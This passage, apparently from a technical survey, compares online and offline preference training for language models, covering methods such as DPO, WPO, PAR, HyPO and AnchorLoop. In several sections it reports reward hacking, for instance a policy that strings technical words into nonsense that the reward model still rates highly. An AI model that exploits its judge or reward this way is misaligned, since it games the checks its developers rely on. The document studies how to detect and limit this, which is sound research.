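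In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own pairs as from stored ones. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own pairs as from stored ones, but it did best overall with stored pairs followed by its own. For the other three models, stored pairs were better in every comparison, though some of the differences are too small to mean much, especially for Pythia, where they never exceeded 0.6 points.

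Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on the first three models with the SLiC loss instead of DPO's. The pattern was similar except for Llama-3, which reached 28.9 with stored pairs and then fell to 12.7 after a round on its own pairs. With DPO, it had reached 40.6 after the same sequence.

Sun and colleagues propose an explanation for the pattern in which training has two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about what the judge prefers and improves most when trained on varied responses. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write fairly good responses and improves most when trained on high-quality ones.

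They tested this by giving Zephyr pairs written by Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the stored pairs. At first, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from Llama-3's pairs and 12.7 from the stored ones. After a round of training on the stored pairs, it gained 8.6 points from Llama-3's pairs and 3.0 from more stored ones. Zephyr had written neither set, so the change can't simply depend on whether the pairs were its own. But in that second round, it gained 12.5 points from its own pairs.

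### How much the two stages explain

Sun and colleagues also provide a test to decide which pairs to use next:

1. Take two stored responses and two of the model's own responses to each prompt.
2. Have the judge compare each stored response with each of the model's own, which makes four comparisons.
3. If the model's own responses win more than half of all comparisons, train on its own pairs. Otherwise, train on stored ones.

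Zephyr's own responses won 40% of comparisons at the start, and the test correctly predicted that stored pairs would be more useful for training. After a round on stored pairs, its responses won 66%, and its own pairs became more useful, as the test predicted. After a round on its own pairs, its responses won 58%, but the test wrongly favored its own pairs, which added only 5.5 points while stored pairs added 8.5. Across both training methods, the test predicted the better source in 22 of 24 cases.

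That record is less impressive than it looks, because a rule chosen with hindsight that always gave Llama-3 its own pairs and every other model stored pairs would have been right 20 times. Only Zephyr moved from one stage to the other, so the evidence for a sequence of stages comes from a single model.

The stages are also partly a new description of the results. Sun and colleagues define them by which kind of pair helps more, so saying that Phi-2 was in the injection stage doesn't explain why it gained more from stored pairs. Developers can use the test to make a real prediction, because they can run it before training, but it measures whose responses the judge prefers, not how varied they are. A simpler explanation, that a model should train on whichever source provides better responses, would fit almost as well. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had already explained a similar result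 this way in *WPO*, where stored pairs were slightly better for a Mistral model and on-policy pairs were better for Llama-3. They attributed the difference to the lower quality of Mistral's own samples.

Zephyr's weak first-round result with Llama-3's pairs is the best evidence that variety also matters, since those responses were better than the stored ones. But two responses from the same model are probably closer in quality than responses from two different models. Geng and colleagues' hypothesis would then predict the same result, because the stored pairs differed more in quality.

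### Weighting stored pairs by the current policy

Developers can also keep the stored pairs but change how much each one counts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply the DPO loss for each pair by

w = [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] × [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

A pair of responses gets more weight if the current policy is more likely to generate it than the reference policy was. If the stored pairs came from the reference policy, the weighted average over them equals the average over pairs from the current policy.

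Suppose the reference policy writes three possible essays, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the current policy writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A pair of A and B gets the weight 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and a pair of B and C gets 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. The reference policy produces A and then B in two independent samples with probability 0.15. Multiplying by the weight of 0.4 gives 0.06, the current policy's probability of producing the same two essays in that order.

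The method breaks down for long texts because a pair's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If two essays have 500 tokens each and the policy now gives every token a 1% higher probability, the pair's weight is about 21,000. If every token in another pair of the same length has a 1% lower probability, that pair's weight is about 0.00004, so training on both pairs would in practice use only the first.

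Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights. In their tests on summaries, a cap of about 2.7 gave the highest win rate. The cap stops a few pairs from dominating but does not raise tiny weights. The ratios fell on average during training, so the policy learned from fewer and fewer pairs.

The weighting worked like early stopping. With a weak KL penalty, most of the other methods tested peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then got worse, while the weighted version kept improving or stayed level. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, its win rate against the stored preferred responses was 74.0%, compared with 71.1% for ordinary DPO. But although the weighting stops the damage from old pairs, it doesn't restart progress, because once the policy rarely writes anything like the stored responses, their weights are close to zero and the policy has little left to learn from.

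WPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, avoids extreme weights by averaging over tokens. It multiplies the loss for each pair by w(y_w) × w(y_l), where

w(y) = exp( average over tokens of log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens) )

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If that mean is 0.505 for both responses in one pair and 0.495 for both in another, the weights are about 0.255 and 0.245, so both pairs still count. The final version also adjusts for how certain the policy is at each token, because otherwise even the policy's own samples would get very different weights.

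In exchange for this stability, the weights no longer reproduce the average over the current policy's samples. WPO also doesn't divide by the probability that the original model would write a response, so kinds of responses that are too common in the dataset remain too common. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that WPO is not a correct adjustment for old data, but reports that it consistently improves on DPO. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with stored pairs, WPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3.

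Most of that benefit came from the rejected responses. Weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected response worked about as well as the full method, while weighting them only by the probability of the preferred response usually did worse than DPO. This result agrees with the argument that a policy learns most from faults it still has. The result is harder to reconcile with Olmo 3 Think, whose rejected responses came from a far weaker model and probably contained many mistakes that the trained model no longer made.

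New responses helped Llama-3 more than weighting did. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the stored pairs with a mixture of Llama-3's own responses and GPT-4-turbo's, Llama-3's win rate rose to 44.2% with DPO and 45.8% with WPO. GPT-4-turbo also labelled the new pairs, so part of the gain may come from better labels.

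## The view that a fixed reference is a useful brake

Some researchers accept that a fixed reference eventually stops providing a training signal and consider this an advantage. They argue that once a policy beats the reference on almost every sample, further gains in reward come increasingly from the judge's errors. A reward that levels off at that point keeps the policy from learning to exploit those errors.

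### Less weight on prompts already won

At ByteDance, Xu and colleagues built this idea into a method called Pairwise-RL. Its reward averages the judge's verdicts in both orders, where y is the sampled answer and y* the fixed anchor:

R = ½ × [ P(yes to "is y better than y*?") + P(no to "is y* better than y?") ]

An answer identical to the anchor gets a reward of exactly 0.5, because any bias the judge has towards "yes" cancels out. Training uses PPO to maximise this reward minus a KL penalty.

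Once the policy beats the reference by a wide margin on a prompt, further improvement there adds little reward, so training shifts towards prompts where the two are still close. Xu and colleagues argue that this stops the policy from over-optimising answers that already win. They also derive a limit on how far one update can move the policy, measured by KL divergence. The limit is proportional to the average squared advantage, so if the advantages shrink to a tenth of their size, the limit falls to a hundredth.

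The Pairwise-RL experiments used an in-house model with 70 billion parameters and compared the method with ordinary PPO. The judge was trained on 261,760 human comparisons, and the KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001. Pairwise-RL raised the overall score on internal tests from 50.9 to 52.3. It did better on six of eight public benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions (55.1 against 52.1), and worse on two, including a coding benchmark (45.9 against 47.4).

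Xu and colleagues credit the gains in reasoning mainly to the model exploiting the judge less. But ordinary PPO used a different judge, which scored one answer at a time and agreed with human choices less often on two of three test sets. The gains may therefore come from more accurate judging, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saturation.

Their test of different anchors is more informative. For each anchor, they drew several samples from the initial policy and used a separate reward model to pick the best or worst. The middle column below gives the chance that a new sample from the initial policy is better than the anchor, assuming that reward model ranked perfectly. It didn't, so the true chances were closer to one half.

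| Anchor | Chance that a new sample is better | Score after training a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 83% | 40.1 |
| Single sample | 50% | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 17% | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 9% | 41.1 |
| Best of 30 | 3% | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 2% | 41.2 |

As an anchor, the worst of five samples scored 1.6 points below the best of 30, though it should have done well if early saturation were valuable in itself. Xu and colleagues say that a strong anchor leaves the policy more room to improve. They attribute the low score of single samples to the samples' uneven quality, which makes the same reward mean different things on different prompts. They suspect that beyond 30 samples the reward model's highest scores are no longer trustworthy, so picking by score stops producing better anchors.

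### Passing the lead through a sigmoid

A scoring reward model can provide the same kind of brake. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the scores of stored baseline responses from each new response's score. This difference has no ceiling, so it never saturates. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) adds a ceiling by using log σ(d), where d is the lead over a reference score. The slope of log σ(d) is 0.98 when the response is four points behind, 0.5 when it is level and 0.018 when it is four points ahead, so training concentrates on poor responses. The plain sigmoid σ(d) lacks this effect because it also flattens when a response is far behind.

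Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the plain sigmoid, averaged over M reference responses from the initial policy:

R = (1/M) × [ σ(r − r_ref,1) + … + σ(r − r_ref,M) ]

The method is called Preference as Reward (PAR). At the start of training, responses' leads over the reference are close to zero, where the reward rises fastest. Ten references per prompt worked about as well as one.

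The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. Its reward model picked the better response in about 70% of test pairs. DeepSeek-V3, which played no part in training, then compared each trained model with the initial policy on AlpacaEval:

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the initial policy, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| Unchanged score | 0.1% |
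| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the lead | 47.6% |
| Average of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

With the unchanged score, the reward kept rising while the responses deteriorated. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, the model strung technical words together into nonsense. Clipping also puts an upper limit on the reward, but that limit rises with the running mean, which may be why clipping failed. When Fu and colleagues continued training with the three best methods for a second pass through the data, only PAR kept its win rate.

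These runs are good evidence for a ceiling on the score but weaker evidence for the reference response. Rescaling the score, which uses no reference, came within four points of PAR. In separate runs, capping the score or raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced exploitation. The runs in the table used a coefficient of only 0.005, so the KL penalty did very little to restrain training on the unchanged score. The reference does matter because it sets where the sigmoid is steep. A sigmoid of the raw score, with no reference subtracted, did clearly worse than PAR with one reference.

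The benefit also depends on the algorithm. Under PPO, the unchanged score eventually ruined Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, while PAR kept both stable. Under GRPO, the Llama model's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the unchanged score and ended at only 0.62 with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no lasting exploitation under GRPO, and the unchanged score finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 0.84 against 0.81.

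Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mainly helps the critic, a network in PPO that predicts rewards and becomes unstable when they are very large. This would explain why PAR helps less with GRPO, which has no critic. Another possible explanation is that GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which enlarges the differences that the sigmoid has flattened and so removes much of the brake.

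PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that performance stays near its peak for longer, so the developer has more time to stop training. The reward also levels off while the win rate is still high, so the developer can use that plateau as a signal to stop.

### A scale that does not move

The other argument for a fixed reference is that it helps measure progress. A policy wins half its comparisons with itself even if training makes it worse, so measuring progress requires counting its wins over older versions, as *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) points out.

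In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The model's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash, a fixed opponent not used in training, rose from 12.5% to 67.4% in 400 steps.

Comparing the policy with a recent copy is of limited help in measuring progress. In another self-play run, the model won 50.9% to 52.3% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier. If every 16-step interval produced a real lead worth a 51.7% win rate, and those leads added up, the model would win about 84% of games against the original after 24 intervals. But in a modest number of games, a model that had stopped improving could easily get the same win rates against its recent copy by chance.

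Win rate against a fixed opponent is misleading if the policy also trains against that opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate against that opponent climbed from 0% to 62.5%, much like the progress of the self-play run. But on eight reasoning benchmarks, a model trained on poker against the fixed opponent averaged 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's 34.0, while self-play on poker reached 43.4. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit one opponent's habits. The rules of the game decided who won, so the model was not exploiting a judge. Saturation had not prevented the exploitation either, because the reward was still far from its ceiling at 62.5%.

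The outside opponent also has to be of suitable strength. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 models on 750 prompts, using each model in turn as the anchor for the others. The strongest, o3, beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others differed. The ranking based on o3 correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from all pairs, compared with 0.96 for the mid-level Gemma 3 27B.

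Even with a good anchor, a test needs many prompts to detect that one model is better than another. If the better model comes out ahead on 55% of the prompts that separate the two, the test needs 617 such prompts. With o3 as the anchor, only 45% of prompts separate a typical pair, so the test needs 1,372 prompts in total.

In a long training run, the policy will outgrow any single anchor. A developer can then add a stronger anchor and compare it with the old one. If the policy leads the new anchor by one Bradley-Terry point and the new anchor leads the old one by three, the policy is four points above the old one. This assumes that leads add up, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite evidence that judges sometimes prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A.

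### An anchor that changes between rounds

In *Self-Evolve With a Reference*, Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026) try a compromise called AnchorLoop. One model writes mathematics problems and another, the executor, solves them with the help of Python. There is no answer key, so an attempt scores 1 if it matches the most common answer among the executor's eight attempts and 0 otherwise. The anchor, a copy of the executor from the end of the previous round, stays frozen for a whole round and contributes the most common answer from its own eight attempts.

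Let r_cur be 1 if an attempt matches the executor's majority and r_anc be 1 if it matches the anchor's. The advantage is then

A = 0.4 × A_cur + 0.6 × A_hist

where A_cur is the group advantage calculated from r_cur, and A_hist the one calculated from r_cur − r_anc. Suppose the problem is to count the ways of seating five people at a round table, where rotations count as the same. Five attempts answer 24, which is correct, two answer 120 and one answers 60, while the anchor's majority is 120. Without the anchor, both wrong answers would get −1.29. With it, 60 gets −0.78, 120 gets −1.48 and 24 gets +0.75. (A further weight then scales the whole group.) The anchor therefore pushes the executor away from its old answers, which is hardly what a brake does.

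A_hist is zero when the executor and the anchor have the same majority answer. The anchor also can't restore a learning signal to a group in which all eight of the executor's attempts agree. In the first round with Qwen3-4B-Base, A_hist was zero in 75% of groups early on and 63% later.

The anchor also helps to reward the model that writes the problems. That model earns extra when the executor's attempts agree with one another more than the anchor's do. Liao and colleagues tested the two uses separately and also tried an anchor that never changed. These are average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base after three rounds:

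| Version | Mathematics | Other reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 52.7 | 45.1 |
| Anchor used only to reward problems | 53.6 | 45.9 |
| Anchor used only to train the executor | 54.4 | 46.7 |
| Both, renewed every round | 55.2 | 47.9 |
| Both, anchor always the base model | 53.0 | |

The permanently fixed anchor was barely better than no anchor. After the fourth round, the mathematics score was 56.3 with the renewed anchor and 53.3 with the fixed one. Renewing the anchor every second round gave a best score of 54.4 within five rounds. For comparison, the full method's mathematics score had a standard deviation of about 0.5 across five training runs.

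Liao and colleagues caution that the results don't isolate the anchor's age as the cause or prove that a fixed anchor must become uninformative. While the first model is learning to write problems, the executor and the anchor are identical, so any difference in agreement is sampling noise. Adding this reward still coincided with a gain of 0.9 points. The anchor also made each round 18% longer, and the comparison doesn't correct for that.

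An earlier copy also does not provide an independent check. On the seating problem, Liao and colleagues found a case in their logs where the executor and the anchor gave the same wrong answer, 120, so the anchor's answer did not reveal the error.

### Telling protection from lost learning

A sigmoid reward depends on the size of the lead, regardless of what produced it. If two essays both lead by three points, one through better evidence and the other through flattery, they get the same reward and would gain equally little from further improvement. The brake therefore protects the policy only if exploitation tends to begin at large leads.

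Fu and colleagues found that, across their methods, the reward model's estimated chance of beating the reference followed DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, and much less closely above that. But the sigmoid flattens gradually. At 0.8, the reward still rises at 64% of its maximum rate, and the rate falls below a fifth of the maximum only at about 0.95. The policy can therefore still gain a good deal of reward in the range where the reward model is least reliable. The sigmoid does even less to limit a trick that works early. If the trick adds four points to the raw score of an essay that is level with the reference, the reward jumps from 0.5 to 0.98.

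*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a preliminary test suggesting that removing saturation can speed up exploitation. A judge compared two of the policy's own solutions, and the one it picked earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed single solutions, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness. This counts against the suggestion that tricks shared by all of a policy's samples cancel out. But the test included no fixed reference, so it doesn't show that one would have helped.

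In *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents, a judge compared each report with one by a stronger teacher model. The agent lost almost every time, so its rewards collapsed towards zero and it stopped learning. This saturation had no benefit as a brake, because the agent was still far too weak for over-optimisation to be a danger.

We can't distinguish these cases by the training judge's win rate. If we choose the best of n samples by a judge's scores, the same judge will prefer it to a new sample with probability n/(n + 1), or 99% for n = 99, however flawed the judge is. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) therefore also considers the "hacking gap", the average error in the judge's scores for the selected responses. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this gap grows without limit as n increases.

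Developers can't observe true quality directly, but they can estimate how far the training judge's scores depart from it. They can regularly have both the training judge and an outside judge compare the policy's responses with the same fixed references, on prompts kept out of training. If the training judge's win rate rises while the outside judge's stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the training judge and the brake is worth having. Fu and colleagues measured outside win rates this way and checked 200 of the comparisons by hand. Two of the researchers put the policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%, although each agreed with that judge on only about three quarters of individual verdicts.

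Once the reward has saturated, both win rates may stay flat, in which case the curves can't show whether the policy could have improved further. A developer can test this by training two copies of the saturated policy with the same judge and KL penalty, one against the old reference and the other against a stronger one. If the outside judge prefers the copy trained against the stronger reference, the old reference was only holding back learning. If that copy gains with the training judge but loses with the outside one, the old reference was keeping the policy from overfitting to the training judge.

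## Does the age of the data matter, or only its content?

A stored preference pair never changes, so if the policy learns less from it after a thousand updates than it did at the start, that is because the policy has moved away from the model that generated the two responses. Testing whether this distance matters by itself requires keeping the data the same and changing only when the policy is trained on it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

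### One dataset in two orders

They first removed most of the other differences between online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they called "golden", stood in for human judgement and relabelled four public datasets: Reddit summaries, conversations about helpfulness, conversations about harmlessness, and side-by-side chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena. The policies had 770 million parameters. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, learned from the same pairs and then labelled new pairs that the policy sampled during training. Both policies therefore relied on the same golden labels. Both trained with IPO, a method related to DPO that pulls the margin between two responses towards a fixed target instead of always widening it.

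Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further has had more chance both to improve and to exploit its judge. In both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest leads on summaries and helpfulness, even though it used one setting throughout while the offline runs included a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths.

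Tang and colleagues tested whether the age of the data matters by using the record of an online run, which contains every pair the policy sampled and the verdict on each. A new policy trained offline on this record in its original order repeats the online run almost exactly, because it starts from the same model and makes the same updates. They then shuffled the record, so that the new policy saw the same pairs at different points in its training. On most of the datasets, it did little better than ordinary offline training, so having the right pairs was not enough.

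Shuffling makes some data too old for the policy being trained and some too new. In a fully shuffled run of 4,000 updates, a pair is used on average about 1,300 updates before or after the policy that generated it, with both directions equally likely. The test therefore shows that a mismatch between the policy and its data does harm, whether the data come from an earlier or a later policy.

Some of their other results limit this conclusion. On Chat Arena, training on the shuffled record came close to online training. A little shuffling did no harm on any dataset they show, and performance dropped only once the order was thoroughly mixed. The loss also mattered. With a simpler loss that only trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair, the shuffled record worked about as well as online training. A good response is probably worth imitating whoever wrote it, but lowering the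 probability of a bad one helps only if the policy might write something like it.

The offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, as their loss trained them to do. The online policies ranked only about half correctly but wrote better responses. Offline training widened the margin between winning and losing responses by lowering the probability of both, with a larger drop for the losing ones.

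The order of the data may also matter less for larger models. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy's size to 3 billion and then 11 billion parameters, the gap between training on the shuffled record and training online narrowed on two of the three tasks. The gap between ordinary offline data and online training closed more slowly. Even their largest policy is small by today's standards, so the original result may overstate how much a wrong order hurts current training.

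### Excellent pairs from a distant policy

The shuffled record has a weakness as a test because it contains many poor responses from early in the online run. Shuffling moves some of them to the end, where they might undo what the policy has learned. Tang and colleagues therefore built a dataset without poor responses. They sampled both responses in every pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden model label the pairs. Then they trained the starting model on these pairs for 20,000 steps.

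Offline training barely improved the policy. According to the theory behind IPO, a policy trained offline should outperform the one that wrote the data, but here it was far worse. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails because it assumes that every possible response has some chance of appearing in the dataset, while in practice a trained policy writes only a narrow range of texts.

Two further datasets suggest that the earlier pairs lacked responses close to what the starting model writes. One dataset paired responses from the online policy after 4,000 steps with responses from the policy after 800 steps, so the two differed clearly in quality, but these pairs also helped little. The other paired responses from the 800-step policy with responses from the starting model, and training worked much better. It was not clearly better or worse than training on the original stored pairs, which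 were also close to what the starting model wrote because that model had learned to imitate both responses in every pair.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reliable difference in quality is enough, although Geng and colleagues had also found that pairs from two much stronger models could make a policy worse. Closeness to the policy cannot be all that matters either, since the weaker models in Sun and colleagues' experiments gained more from other models' responses than from their own. But for the models Tang and colleagues trained, the newest and best pairs were nearly useless, while older and worse pairs that were close to the policy worked.

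### What the dataset never shows

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain the gap by the coverage of the dataset, meaning how much probability it gives to the responses a policy might write. They assume that the reference policy wrote the stored responses, and require

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every prompt x and response y

Global coverage requires this to hold for every possible policy π, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, but that local coverage is enough for online training with a reward model.

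An example with three essays, A, B and C, shows why. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the reference policy writes each half the time and never writes C, so no stored pair contains C. The DPO loss depends only on how the odds between A and B have changed. A policy that writes A 10% of the time, B 10% and C 80% therefore has exactly the same loss as the reference policy, however bad C is. Online training would expose the problem at once, because the policy would sample C and the KL penalty on that sample would be infinite. DPO's loss is derived from the same penalty but is computed only on the stored responses.

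Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even under a stricter condition, where the policy's implied rewards for A and B must each be nearly correct, not just the difference between them. If both implied rewards are too low by 0.01 and β is 0.1, A and B together lose about 9.5% of their probability, all of which can go to C.

Their guarantees have the same form for both methods. The shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C × √ε, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on stored responses. For DPO, C is the global value. For online training, it is the local value for policies with

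D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′ / β

where R′ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the reward model can give. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the divergence can't exceed 20.

A real language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so global coverage always holds for some C. But if the reference policy gives a 500-token essay an average probability of 0.5 per token, C has to be more than 10^150, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local value can also be very large, because it may grow exponentially with the divergence. The theory explains why online training is safer, but it can't predict how large the difference will be for an actual model.

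### Old pairs with fresh, unlabelled samples

Song and colleagues turned the explanation into a method, hybrid preference optimisation or HyPO. Each update goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of stored pairs and calculate the ordinary DPO loss.
2. Sample new responses from the current policy. No judge compares them.
3. Use these samples to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy, and add it to the loss as a penalty.

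Online training renews both the labelled pairs and the samples, whereas HyPO keeps the old labelled pairs and adds only fresh, unlabelled samples, so any gain over DPO can't come from new preference labels. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 46.4%, and that of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% to 50.5%. Divergence from the reference policy also fell, from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. The win rates were still below published results for PPO on the same task.

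In chat, the gains were smaller. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 28.4 on AlpacaEval after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, it scored 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of this model, which may have limited both methods.

Missing responses don't always cause trouble, because a model can generalise from the ones it has seen. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features lie on a line. Suppose essay A is all padding, B is half padding and half evidence, and C is all evidence. The stored pairs contain only A and B, with B preferred, and the policy starts by writing each essay a third of the time. If its score for an essay depends only on the shares of padding and evidence, training it to favour B over A by two to one changes the probabilities to 14% for A,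 29% for B and 57% for C. Both stored essays become less likely, and C, the best essay, becomes more likely even though it was not in the data. The data didn't need to include C because A and B covered its features. This kind of generalisation can also go too far, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings.

### Learning to judge before learning to write

Neither explanation settles a puzzle that Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) raise in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* about the usual form of online training. The reward model learns from the same stored pairs that DPO would use, so its score for a fresh sample is only a guess based on old human preferences. Passing the data through a reward model can lose information but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that online and offline training should end with the same policies if reward models and policies can express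 the same set of preferences and every step finds the exact optimum. This result holds regardless of the dataset's coverage.

In practice the two did not end in the same place. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both kinds of training. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and learned from the same pairs. For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model's favourite and least favourite formed a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies' summaries with human ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, in a later version, gives these win rates:

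| Training | 1.4B policy | 2.8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

"Online" meant that the policy generated one large set of samples before the round began, so these pairs also became outdated during training. The gain did not require new samples at every step.

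Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a reward model can find a fairly simple rule that accounts for the human choices. Training then only has to find the policy that scores best under that rule. DPO learns a policy directly from the same pairs, and it searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs in complicated ways that don't carry over to new prompts.

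Several of their results fit this account. Reward models ranked unseen pairs more accurately than DPO policies of the same size. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simple. Adding fresh samples for nearly three times as many prompts barely raised the win rate, so the number of fresh samples was not what had held offline training back.

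They also tested two tasks where the advantage of online training should disappear. In the first, models wrote two-word summaries, which is hardly more complex than judging them. Offline DPO reached a win rate of 21.9%, and a further online round reached 23.2%. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human summary that the models never see. A judge would have to know the hidden summary, and a model that knew it could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354 and the online round scored 0.352.

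Both predictions held, but each result has another possible explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a dataset can cover them much better, and Song and colleagues' theory therefore also predicts a smaller gap. With ROUGE-L, the reward model was probably inaccurate because it had no access to the hidden text, and fresh samples scored by an inaccurate reward model would help little under any theory.

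### Where the three explanations disagree

The explanations are compatible, since more than one cause may be at work, but they lead to different expectations for some of these experiments. The predictions below follow from each explanation taken alone, although its proponents did not always state them:

| Experiment | Data must be close to the policy | Dataset coverage matters | A simple judge matters | Result |
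|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training on a shuffled online record | Gap remains | Gap narrows | Gap narrows | Gap mostly remained, except on Chat Arena |
| Old pairs with a KL penalty on fresh samples | Little gain | Large gain | Little gain | Clear gain, but still below PPO |
| Two-word summaries | Gap remains | Gap narrows | Gap vanishes | Gap of about one point |
| Stored pairs written by the starting model itself | No gap in the first round | Gap remains | Gap remains | Roughly no gap in the first round |

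The shuffled record is the result that is hardest to reconcile with the simple-judge explanation. A standard reward model had already supplied every preference label in the record, so an offline policy trained on it should have received most of the benefit. The policy's success with the imitation loss suggests that the benefit was available, but that a loss which pushes responses apart couldn't use it when the data was out of order.

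The last row comes from another experiment by Swamy and colleagues, who replaced the varied stored pairs with pairs written by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. A first online round starting from that model then did about as well as offline DPO. This is consistent with the benefit coming from pairs close to the policy, since the stored pairs were already close. An online round starting from the offline DPO policy still raised the win rate. The policy had moved away from the stored pairs by then, which could explain the gain, but the simple-judge explanation also predicts it.

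Swamy and colleagues object to the coverage explanation because their online and offline runs used the same penalty and still differed. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the same formula penalized different responses in the two cases. A DPO loss on fresh samples restrains the policy on responses it actually writes.

All three explanations concern a judge whose only information comes from the stored pairs. If a person or a stronger model judges the fresh samples, the new verdicts add information that can't be recovered from the old pairs. This happened in Guo and colleagues' experiments with a large judge and in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, where the judges did not depend on the stored pairs. Their large gains from online training are a good reason to use it, but not evidence for one explanation over another.

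### Why training systems use slightly old samples

Mild shuffling did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiment, which matters because keeping samples perfectly fresh slows training. In strictly on-policy training, the processors that write responses and those that update the policy take turns, so each group sits idle while the other works. One very long answer can delay a whole batch. Asynchronous training lets both work at once, with an older copy of the policy writing the next batch while the policy trains on the current one. Lambert notes that most recent results with language models come from training that is slightly off-policy, and therefore slightly outside what the theory covers. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO adds another delay because the update has to wait until every response in a group is complete, and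 the finished ones grow older in the meantime.

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how old training samples can be before a policy learns less well from them. The policy generated enough responses for N updates at a time, so a larger N meant older samples. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model was trained for 256 updates to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger reward model replaced human judges in the final evaluation.

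With PPO, N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar win rates, and larger values gave steadily lower ones. But every run lay on roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, so old samples slowed learning without increasing the divergence needed to reach a given win rate. The fully offline policies in Tang and colleagues' study had lower win rates at the same divergence. A moderate delay therefore seems to slow training, while never renewing the data also lowers the quality a policy can reach.

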